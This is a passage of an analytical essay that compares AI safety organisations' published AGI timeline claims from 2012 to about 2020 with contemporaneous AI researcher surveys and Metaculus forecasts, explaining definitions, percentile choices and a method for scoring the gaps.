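# AI safety outreach and AGI forecasts: how timeline claims compared with the expert surveys and Metaculus forecasts of their day

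## How a timeline claim can be compared with a forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly what humans can do intellectually. There is no generally accepted test for it, and informed estimates of when it will arrive have differed by decades. The date matters to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because much of the field's work is useful only if it is finished before those systems exist. Organisations that promote AI safety therefore talk about dates when they recruit researchers, advise students, petition governments and ask for money.

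An *outreach claim* is a dated public statement about when advanced AI may arrive. Other groups have collected forecasts of much the same event. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys AI researchers. Metaculus, a forecasting website, gathers predictions from its users, and the Forecasting Research Institute runs panels of people with a good forecasting record. Any of these forecasts can serve as a *benchmark* for an outreach claim. The claim is *ahead* of the benchmark if it gives an earlier date or a higher probability, *behind* if it gives a later date or a lower probability, and *level* if the two are about the same. A benchmark may be wrong, so a claim that is ahead of every forecast of its day could still turn out right.

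No published study appears to have made this comparison systematically. The evidence consists of scattered statements with known dates, from about 2012 onwards, and each has to be compared with the forecasts of its own time.

### The texts and the forecasts

Career advice is the most detailed kind of outreach text. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reviews the views of five groups of experts and concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion. Grantmakers such as Open Philanthropy explain why they fund AI safety, and may give a date as part of the reason. Campaign groups such as PauseAI have to make their case on a web page that a visitor may read for a minute. Open letters need many signatories to agree, which tends to discourage exact years and percentages. The heads of AI companies also predict AGI, and sooner than most, but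 they are selling AI, so their statements are neither outreach claims nor benchmarks.

The longest-running source of forecasts is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Its leader says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its respondents have published at leading AI venues. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, separately lists surveys of people who work on AI safety. People who take jobs in AI safety usually already accept that advanced AI could come fairly soon, so agreement between such a survey and an outreach text is weak confirmation. These surveys also don't always include a question about dates. In one quoted in the forum post *AGI x-risk timelines*, people working on AI risk were asked how large the existential risk was, and their median answer was 30%, with no year given.

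Metaculus has a practical advantage over surveys because its users can change their forecasts whenever they like, so in principle there is a forecast for almost any day since 2020. Superforecasters are people selected for a strong record in forecasting near-term events, mostly political and economic. Eighty of them took part in a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October of that year, a month before ChatGPT came out, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI timelines with the Forecasting Research Institute.

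### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Each of these sources defines the milestone it asks about, rather than asking only about "AGI". AI Impacts asks some researchers about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about *full automation of labour* (FAOL), which is reached when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans. For HLMI, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, to ignore cases like jury service, where being human is itself the advantage, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

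In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the 50% date is 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. Since occupations are made up of tasks, one would expect the two dates to be similar, and no one has a satisfying explanation for the 69-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. HLMI is a better match for a claim about AGI, because AGI is about what a system can do rather than which jobs disappear. HLMI is still stricter than what most people mean by AGI, since "every task" includes physical work such as plumbing.

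The 2047 figure also needs some care because it comes from an average of fitted curves, not from the median of respondents' answers. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half gave the chance they saw in 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, then averaged the curves year by year. If one researcher gives HLMI an 80% chance by 2035 and another gives it 10%, the averaged curve gives 45%, which matches neither researcher's view. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

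*Transformative AI* is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns AI's effect on the world, so machines that only complement human workers could meet it. For this reason Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a well-known forecasting report for Open Philanthropy, treats HLMI as the stronger condition. Whether forecasters agree depends on how one defines the effect. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for a system that passes a fixed list of tests was 2060. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked about AI that fully substitutes for human labour or has a comparably profound effect, and the superforecasters' median was a 13% chance by 2070. For transformative AI, which the organisers defined by a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, it was 3.8%. More people answered the follow-up, and they had no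 incentive to be accurate, but this can hardly explain the whole difference. An outreach claim about "transformative AI" and a forecast about passing tests therefore concern quite different events.

Metaculus has two questions that are easy to confuse. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), here called "the weak-AGI question", opened in January 2020, and Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), here called "the AGI question", opened that August. Metaculus once titled the weak-AGI question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so an old reference to "the Metaculus date for AGI" may well concern the easier test. The full criteria of the AGI question also appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a betting site that resolves by the Metaculus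 rules.

| | Weak-AGI question | AGI question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve | 90% average accuracy on a large set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject |
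| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile of human students on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, with one answer allowed per problem |
| Acting in an environment | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, with suitable robotic hardware |
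| Human yardstick | Easy for a typical college-educated person | Possible for at least some people |

Both questions require a single unified system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem. Four separate programs joined together would therefore not count.

The AGI question is the harder test. Its judges are instructed to be hostile, its exam covers specialist fields in which few people would score 90%, and its model car task requires robotics, where progress has lagged. Forecasters evidently agree, since on 30 December 2024 their median forecast was October 2026 for the weak-AGI question and about the end of 2031 for the AGI question. Still, a system could conceivably pass the AGI test but fail the weak-AGI one, because only the weak-AGI question limits SAT papers in the training data and hours of play, and both limits test how quickly a system learns.

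People who have examined the criteria closely tend to find fault with them. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the conversation test is the hardest of the four weak-AGI criteria because it is the only one with an opponent. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous*, argues that someone could perhaps fine-tune an existing language model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the Atari game, producing a unified system without much generality. 80,000 Hours criticizes the AGI question as both too strict and too loose. The robotics clause could keep a system that already does remote office work from qualifying, yet a system could meet every criterion without being able to carry out long projects or have a new scientific idea. The wording has also changed, and the February 2026 version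 preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* (2026) no longer requires 75% in every subject, only the 90% average.

### Medians, quartiles and the 10% year

A forecast of AGI spreads probability over many years. The *median year* is the year by which the forecast gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The *10% year*, the lower *quartile* and the upper quartile are the corresponding years for 10%, 25% and 75%. One copy of Metaculus's AGI question gives a lower quartile of June 2027, a median of November 2031 and an upper quartile of April 2042. These figures match those that 80,000 Hours reports for December 2024. The later half of that range is more than twice as long as the earlier half. A forecast can stretch further after the median than before it because AGI cannot arrive in the past but has no latest possible date.

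A writer can accurately quote any of these years, but the choice considerably changes the reader's impression. 80,000 Hours compares its five groups by the year by which each gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving, which is about 2032 for the surveyed researchers. The same researchers' median is 2047.

Some people in AI safety think a timeline claim should quote an early year from a forecast, such as the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. *AGI x-risk timelines*, a forum post from early 2022, argues that if AGI threatens everyone alive, the year that matters is the deadline for adequate preparation. A planner who sets that deadline at the median year accepts a 50% chance of being too late, compared with 10% for a planner who uses the 10% year. The post describes a 10% chance of AGI within ten years as "crunch time" and borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell,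 who said that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing in the next 10 to 15 years, humanity would not wait for the odds to reach 50%. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that if 30% of experts expected your aeroplane to explode, you would not ignore them because the other 70% disagreed.

This seems right as planning advice, or at least it is how people treat other serious risks, but commenters on the post disputed its facts. The author had claimed an increasingly broad consensus on a 10% chance within ten years, citing Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who put the chance at more than 10% within fourteen. One commenter replied that Karnofsky's estimate was for fourteen years rather than ten, and that one person's estimate is not a consensus, however many experts he had talked to. Another cited a 2019 survey of researchers that gave about 8% by 2032. The author answered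 that 6 or 7% instead of 10% would hardly change what anyone should do. That is fair, though it also makes the 10% threshold look rather arbitrary. The risk also depends on how likely AGI is to cause a catastrophe, and the author wanted a survey to ask how likely that would be if AGI arrived in the 10% year.

The 10% year has the advantage of changing less than the median when the question is worded differently. In the journal article Korzekwa co-authored on the 2023 survey, the 10% year is 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, a difference of ten years, while the medians differ by 69 years. However, the 10% year depends on the thin early end of the curve, where a few respondents who give very early dates and the choice of curve can shift it.

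A timeline claim should be compared with a forecast at the same percentile. An organisation that wrote in late 2023 of "a one in ten chance by 2027" would have matched the surveyed researchers' 10% estimate exactly. Comparing that claim with their median of 2047 would make it look twenty years earlier than their forecast.

### From a sentence to a gap

The comparison takes five steps.

1. Date the claim, from a copy of the text saved at the time. Web pages change without notice.
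2. Record the event, the year and the probability in the words of the text.
3. Choose the benchmark with the nearest definition, among those that reflect the same evidence.
4. Read off the probability that the benchmark gives for the claimed year. Where the year falls between two published points, draw a straight line between them.
5. Record the gap.

There are two ways to express the gap:

*Gap in years = benchmark median year − claimed median year*

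*Gap in probability = claimed probability − benchmark's cumulative probability at the claimed year*

In both cases, a positive number means that the claim is ahead. The gap in years is easier to picture, but it can be calculated only if the text states a median, and many texts give only a probability by a certain year, such as "a 10% chance by 2036". The gap in probability works for any claim with a year and a percentage.

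The third step is complicated by the gap between a benchmark's collection and its publication, which can be long. AI Impacts collected its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the survey's 50% date for HLMI was 2042. No outreach writer in early 2025 could have quoted that date, yet it is the best record of what researchers thought at the time. The record should include both the collection and publication dates, because the survey is a fair test of whether outreach matched expert opinion but not of whether the writer was careless.

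It also helps to read the benchmark's question in full. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most resembles a scenario of "rapid" progress. The average answer was 23%. According to the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, its report first presented this figure as the probability that the scenario would happen, and the institute restored the original wording after readers objected.

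A timeline claim may also be taken from the benchmark it is compared with. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks people who state a timeline to say whose view they have adopted. If an organisation has adopted the Metaculus median, comparing its claim with Metaculus can only show whether it copied the number correctly. The benchmarks also draw on one another. Hadshar quotes team notes from the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters appealed to Metaculus, Cotra and the AI Impacts survey.

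Much outreach gives no percentage. Words such as "likely", "probably" or "we expect" imply more than 50%, so 50% is the lowest probability that can fairly be attributed to them, and the implied median is no later than the year named. "May", "might" and "could" state only a possibility. "AGI may arrive by 2030" is compatible with both 5% and 60%, so treating 2030 as the median would make a cautious writer seem bold. The record lists such a claim as a possibility, alongside the benchmark's probability for that year, but gives no gap between them. Claims that AGI is coming "soon", or within our lifetimes, name no year and so can't be scored. They are still worth recording, because being vague about dates is also a way of addressing the public.

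### A worked example

Suppose an AI safety organisation had written "AGI is likely by 2035" on its website in December 2024. The event is AGI, the year is 2035 and the probability is at least 50%.

The survey of AI researchers already in print was from October 2023, and it gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The year 2035 is eight years into that 20-year span, so a straight line between the two points adds 16 percentage points to the 10% and puts the researchers' figure at about 26%. This method makes the claim look slightly worse than it should, because 80,000 Hours places the researchers' 25% year in the early 2030s, and a line that starts from 25% in 2032 reaches 30% in 2035. The verdict on the claim is the same with either figure.

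The Metaculus median for the AGI question was November 2031, so the forecasters gave a better than 50% chance of AGI by 2035. The upper quartile was April 2042, and interpolating linearly between the two dates gives a 57% chance by the start of 2035 and 60% by the end of that year.

The superforecasters' 2022 forecast is harder to compare because it was two years old. 80,000 Hours gives the year by which they saw a 25% chance of AGI as 2047 in one place and 2048 in another, so they put the chance by 2035 well below 25%. Hadshar gives more detailed figures, with a 5% chance by 2035 and a median of 2060. 80,000 Hours says the superforecasters used the same definition as Metaculus, but the two differed slightly, since the tournament's list had *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. *Montezuma's Revenge* looks like the easier task, so the definition cannot explain why the superforecasters'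 date was so much later.

| Benchmark | Median | Chance by 2035 | Gap in years | Gap in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 (HLMI) | 2047 | about 26% | +12 | +24 points |
| Metaculus AGI question, December 2024 | November 2031 | 57 to 60% | −3 | −7 to −10 points |
| Superforecasters, October 2022 | 2060 | about 5% | +25 | +45 points |

The invented sentence gives a much earlier date than the researchers and the superforecasters, but roughly the same date as Metaculus, or a slightly later one. If the speaker meant 60% by "likely", the claim would match the Metaculus figure almost exactly. The three-year gap is also small for a forecast that moves this much. By 22 February 2025, the Metaculus median had moved about 20 months earlier, to April 2030. Using the researchers' own answers from December 2024 would still leave the sentence seven years earlier than their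 median of 2042.

The result depends on the choice of benchmark and panel. The sentence's date is 81 years earlier than the FAOL forecast, but eight years later than the weak-AGI question's median of October 2026. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI, gave 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050 on its own definition of AGI. A straight line between those figures gives about 39% by 2035. Anyone making the comparison has to choose the definition before looking at the gap, because choosing afterwards would let them reach any verdict they liked.

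### Which texts to compare

The obvious texts to compare with forecasts are dated copies of prominent organisations' introductory pages. These pages have the most readers, and an organisation can hardly disown them as the opinion of one employee. The date of the copy matters because a page can fall behind the forecasts it quotes if its figures are not updated. *Shrinking AGI timelines* quotes Metaculus as of December 2024 but also discusses AI 2027, a scenario that appeared in April 2025. Readers of that version saw a Metaculus median of 2031 after the actual median had moved to 2030.

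Choosing cases in this way can bias the result in either direction. Startling predictions attract links, quotations and archived copies, so they are easier to find years later than dull ones, which makes outreach look further ahead of the forecasts than it was. Relying on large organisations' introductory pages can have the opposite effect. These organisations have editors and reputations to protect, so the pages are probably more careful than the talks, social media posts and fundraising emails that reach many of the same people but leave fewer traces. The scoring rules can also bias the result, because a gap can be calculated only when a writer commits to a year and a probability. Writers who do so have often just looked up the forecasts, so their claims may be closer to the benchmarks than those of writers who say "soon". A tally of such cases can show that outreach was sometimes ahead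 of the forecasts and by how much, but not how often.

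## 2012 to 2017: early appeals and the first surveys of AI researchers

Before 2012, organisations could quote only a few small polls of experts on when human-level AI would arrive, and the answers depended a good deal on who was asked. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 123 people said when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". At a 2011 conference on machine intelligence, 35 people gave a median year of 2050 for human-level AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes both polls as background to its own survey, the one that AI safety organisations went on to quote.

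### The Müller and Bostrom survey

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. This is a lower standard than the one AI Impacts later set under the same name, since a machine could meet it while being useless at a large minority of jobs. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine, assuming that science continued without major disruption, or ticked a box marked "never". The table gives the median answers.

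| Group | Answered | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
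| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

People from the two AGI conferences strongly influenced the combined median of 2040, since they supplied 42% of the answers. Müller and Bostrom described them as committed to the view that AI research should return to the pursuit of general intelligence. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050, so 2050 is probably a better estimate than 2040 of what AI researchers in general thought in 2013.

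Who chose to reply may also have affected the results. Two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and the invitation said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To find out whether other sceptics had stayed away too, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents by personal email. They got three more replies, too few to settle the question. The two from the most-cited group gave earlier dates than that group's median, and the one from the philosophy conference gave later dates than that group's median.

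Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of their averages, which makes the dates look slightly too early. Only 4% of respondents answered "never" for a 50% chance, but about 17% did for a 90% chance, so the 90% years in particular would be later if "never" counted as a very late date.

### The survey of 2016

The first AI Impacts survey drew on a much larger and better-defined population. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 (21%) responded. The invitation did not mention the topic, which should have made the survey less attractive to people with strong views on it. Grace and colleagues also looked up a sample of non-respondents and found that they differed little from respondents in citations,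 seniority, gender or country.

For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), now defined more strictly to cover every task, the averaged forecast gave a 10% chance within nine years (2025) and a 50% chance within 45 (2061). For full automation of labour (FAOL), it gave a 10% chance within 20 years (2036) and a 50% chance within 122 (2138). Respondents disagreed very widely. Those with a first degree from Asia put the 50% date for HLMI 30 years away, while those with one from North America put it 74 years away.

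The form of the question also affected the answers. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer of 40 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. Since these are two ways of asking the same thing, many researchers seem not to have had a settled forecast.

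The 40-year answer is the fairest one to compare with Müller and Bostrom's result, because their respondents also named years and both figures are plain medians. AI Impacts converts it to 2057 and notes that earlier surveys had given median dates between 2035 and 2050. The later date was odd after several years of rapid progress in machine learning. One reason for it is that Grace and her co-authors had tightened the definition, partly because they feared that people had read the old one as a fairly low level of performance.

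Sources differ on the 2061 date from the 2016 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeats it, but a later paper gives 2058. Re-analysis is a plausible reason, because the date comes from averaged curves and can move when someone changes the code or cleans the data differently. The 2022 survey's 50% date moved from 2059 to 2060 this way, with no new answers. The three-year difference is larger and may have another cause, but it would not change any of the verdicts below.

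### What the organisations claimed

In April 2016 the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours published a new profile of the risks from AI. Its announcement, *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, says that many experts see a significant chance of machines that surpass human abilities "sometime during this century". The grantmaker Open Philanthropy had until then been just as vague. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early investigation that cites documents from 2015, calls it plausible that "some time this century" algorithms will do many or all human cognitive tasks. It summarises Müller and Bostrom's results as a "substantial probability" in 10 to 40 years.

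Open Philanthropy published its own forecast on 6 May 2016, when it was about to make AI risk a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident the most thorough possible investigation would arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident it would arrive at 1% or more. For comparison, he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years at no more than 5%.

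Karnofsky based his estimate less on surveys than on long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who had been listing the core problems that AI research still had to solve. The list did not look especially long, and none of the problems clearly required decades of trial and error. He acknowledged that the advisers were friends of his, early in their careers and not a representative sample, and he did not expect to convince outsiders because most of the conversations were undocumented. Among survey samples, he considered the most-cited group in Müller and Bostrom's survey the most useful available, but thought that even these respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts. He also suspected that people who answer such questions are unusually enthusiastic about AI, which would make their forecasts too early,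 and that they overlook how fast the field is growing, which would make their forecasts too late.

The following year his colleague Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme, repeated the estimate to an audience of effective altruists, giving a chance of more than 10% by 2036 (*Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, 2017). He named the year because Open Philanthropy had said "20 years" in 2016 and did not want to keep saying it every year. Naming a fixed year is a good habit because, as Müller and Bostrom remark, predictions in this field tend to land about 25 years ahead whenever they are made. Dewey added that a major test for grants was whether the work would be useful if AGI came within about 20 years. Open Philanthropy was thus planning around an early date that it did not claim was the most likely.

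The Foundational Research Institute, a group concerned above all with preventing suffering, published its appeal in November 2016. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* puts the chance that machines will surpass human intelligence this century at above 15%, "even under highly conservative assumptions", and adds that it could happen within a couple of decades. For expert opinion it quotes only the most-cited group, but more fully than other appeals do, giving both the medians, 2024 and 2050, and the means, 2034 and 2072. The means are later because a few respondents named very distant years.

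The 80,000 Hours profile of 2017 is the most detailed of these texts. Robert Wiblin, then the organisation's research director, wrote it, and an undated repost on another website preserves his wording. He reports that 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers answered a survey, and that more than half of those 29 saw a greater than 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050 and a greater than 10% chance by 2024. Later, answering the objection that it is too early to work on the problem, he writes that surveys show a significant chance, "perhaps around 10%", of human-level AI in 10 to 20 years. In his summary, he says that experts give it a better than even chance in the 21st century.

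Wiblin presented none of this as a firm prediction. He warned that many past forecasts had been completely wrong and linked to an article arguing that experts do not regard superintelligent AI as a threat. He compared AI safety work to fire insurance, which people buy without being sure their house will burn down.

### Scoring the claims

The table compares the organisations' own estimates with three benchmarks: the estimates of the most-cited group in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and the 2016 HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Figures between published points are again linear interpolations.

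| Claim | Stated chance | Most-cited group, 2013 | HLMI, 2016 | FAOL, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, April 2016: superintelligence this century | "significant" | over 90% (for HLMI) | over 50% | about 35% |
| Karnofsky, May 2016: transformative AI by 2036 | at least 10% | 28% | 22% | 10% |
| *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, November 2016: AI surpasses humans this century | above 15% | over 90% | over 50% | about 35% |
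| Wiblin, 2017: human-level AI by 2027 to 2037 | around 10% | 15 to 30% | 12 to 23% | under 10% to 10% |
| Wiblin, 2017: human-level AI this century | over 50% | over 90% | over 50% | about 35% |
| Dewey, 2017: transformative AI by 2036 | over 10% | 28% | 22% | 10% |

Outreach estimates gave early arrival a lower probability than the researchers' HLMI forecasts did. Open Philanthropy's 10% is 18 points below the figure for the most-cited group and 12 points below the 2016 figure. The real difference is arguably larger, because Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI included systems that excel in only a few important fields, an easier milestone than HLMI that should therefore be more likely.

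This verdict is uncertain for two reasons. Karnofsky, Dewey and the Foundational Research Institute all gave a minimum rather than a best guess, so their actual expectations may have been higher. The 22% also depends on averaging, which gives a lot of weight to the minority who expect HLMI very soon. When the 2016 survey asked directly for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 10%, exactly Open Philanthropy's figure. Karnofsky published his post three days after the survey opened, so neither number can have influenced the other much. Wiblin's "around 10%" matched the median answer at the far end of his range but was higher than it at the near end, since the median respondent gave only a 1% chance within ten years.

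The claims about the whole century are so weak that they hardly conflict with any forecast. 80,000 Hours wrote of "a significant chance" of superintelligence without giving a number. Superintelligence is a more demanding milestone than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The most-cited group gave a 90% chance of HLMI by 2070, and a 50% chance that machines greatly surpassing humans in most professions would follow within 30 years. Multiplying the two gives about 45% by 2100. This estimate is crude, since the two numbers are medians from separate questions, but it suggests that "a significant chance" was a fair description or an understatement. The Foundational Research Institute's "above 15%" is well below every benchmark, including full automation of labor (FAOL).

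Only one of these estimates implies a median. If experts give human-level AI a better than even chance this century, their median year is no later than 2100. That is a very loose limit, about 50 years after the most-cited group's median and 39 years after the HLMI date of 2061. Only the FAOL median, 2138, is later, and it would be strange to judge a claim about what machines can do by that forecast alone.

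The earliest dates in any appeal of the period came from Müller and Bostrom, whose paper both reported the first survey and made the appeal. They write that, in the experts' view, AI will probably reach overall human ability by 2040 to 2050. They stress that they wanted to gauge opinion, not to obtain well-founded predictions, but they still treat the experts' expectations as reason enough to study the consequences "before it is too late". The early end of the range comes from the AGI conferences, so the summary is up to ten years earlier than the most-cited group's date. It is 11 to 21 years earlier than the HLMI date from the 2016 survey. That survey was not independent of the movement either. Grace and several of her co-authors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute or AI Impacts, and Wiblin recommends both as places to work on AI safety. However, its median was later than the first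 survey's, which would not have helped these researchers if they had wanted early dates to advertise.

### The small sample and the large one

Wiblin and the Foundational Research Institute both used the 29 most-cited respondents to represent expert opinion. This small sample gave earlier dates than the much larger 2016 survey, and an unfriendly reader might suspect that they chose it for that reason. Its median was 2050, which is 11 years before the 2061 from the 2016 survey's averaged curve but seven before that survey's plain median of 2057. The sample's 10% year was also earlier, by one year on the averaged curve and by seven on the plain medians.

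Some of that difference must come from the definition, because a machine that can do most jobs as well as a typical person should arrive before one that outperforms everyone at everything. The respondents' prominence probably doesn't explain it, since Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor seniority predicted a researcher's HLMI date. With only 29 answers, chance could also account for a few years of the difference.

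Wiblin made the cautious choice within Müller and Bostrom's survey by quoting the most-cited group, whose median was 2050. The combined median was 2040 and came from nearly six times as many people. AI Impacts' summary of the survey, *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most-cited group, but those are the combined figures, apparently copied into the wrong row. Wiblin's numbers match the original paper. He errs only slightly, in describing the 100 as computer scientists in general rather than AI researchers, and in writing "more than half", which is a little stronger than a median of exactly 2050 can support.

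Wiblin also may not have been able to use the 2016 survey. The paper came out in May 2017. His profile refers to a review from December 2016 and to spending that "will come to" $9 million in 2017, so he may well have finished it before May. The AI Impacts page of results is dated 14 December 2016, but AI Impacts was still revising it in 2021, so the date doesn't prove that the forecasts were public that early. Karnofsky's post and the first version of the Foundational Research Institute's article certainly came out before the paper.

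The Foundational Research Institute has less of an excuse for leaving the newer survey out of later versions of its article. It revised the article until August 2019, more than two years after the paper appeared, but the discussion of timelines still cited the survey of 29 researchers and not the one of 352. The newer survey would have given readers a later median, though it would not have undermined a claim as modest as a 15% chance by the end of the century.

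## 2018 to 2021: steady researcher surveys, the first Metaculus questions and the "most important century" argument

Between 2018 and 2021, organisations quoting AI researchers on timelines would normally have used the 2016 survey, which gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. Another team asked a similar population similar questions in 2019 but did not publish the forecasts until June 2022, so organisations could not cite them in those years. The forecasts are still good evidence of what researchers thought at the time.

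### The survey of 2019

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted all 2,652 researchers who had published at the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), the conferences that had also supplied the 2016 sample. Most responses arrived between 16 September and 13 October 2019. A technical error had dropped questions from some questionnaires, so the team sent corrected ones in March 2020. Of those contacted, 524 (20%) replied, but many skipped the forecasting questions, and only 289 gave a usable forecast for human-level AI.

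These respondents considered an easier milestone than HLMI. Zhang and colleagues defined *human-level machine intelligence* as the point at which machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks were those in O*NET, a database of the tasks in present-day occupations. HLMI requires machines to do every task both better and more cheaply.

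The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 forecast by their own method and got 2058, which explains why sources disagree about the 2016 date. Their method takes the median of each of the two numbers that determine the shape and scale of a respondent's fitted curve, rather than averaging the curves, so extreme answers affect the result less. In the 2019 data, the choice of method hardly affects the 50% year but does affect the early and late ends of the curve.

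Researchers' expectations appeared to have barely moved in three years, but they may have shifted to a later date, since the easier definition should have produced an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues could test this because they also asked all 352 of the 2016 respondents to forecast again using the old definition. They received 84 replies and matched 49 to an earlier forecast. The 50% date for this group moved from 2062 to 2076.

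With only 49 people, the 14-year delay was not statistically significant. The result also depended on how the question was asked. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed years, one test showed a shift towards later dates that would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, while the same test showed essentially no shift among people who gave years for fixed probabilities. Since Zhang and colleagues ran several tests, one result at the 3% level is weak evidence. The results support saying only that researchers' dates stayed the same or moved slightly later, and did not move earlier.

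The new respondents' timelines also depended on the form of the question. Zhang and colleagues report that people who named years gave timelines 57% shorter than people who stated probabilities. The real figure is nearer 43%, because their model predicts the logarithm of the number of years, and a coefficient of −0.57 on that scale multiplies the years by about 0.57. They warn that the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors they tested, but the 2016 survey had found the same effect.

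Researchers surveyed in 2019 did give earlier dates than those surveyed in 2016 for 13 of 18 particular milestones. They expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034 rather than 2059, and to beat professional game testers at all Atari games by 2024 rather than late 2033. Within six months of the survey, DeepMind announced a system that reached the human benchmark on those games. Yet a respondent's dates for the milestones did not predict that respondent's date for human-level machine intelligence. Perhaps researchers thought these milestones had little to do with human-level AI, or had never tried to connect the two forecasts.

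Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, which both support AI safety work, helped fund the survey. Its dates, 2060 and 2076, were not early ones they could quote.

### The first forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus opened the weak-AGI question on 18 January 2020. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, about 20 people took part at first, and their median forecast was about 2050.

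This first median was not independent of the surveys, because Metaculus described two of them in the original wording of the question. In one, half of the researchers saw a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, and in the other, the middle half of the probability ran from 2040 to well past 2100. A forecaster with no firm view who read these dates would have found it easy to answer 2050.

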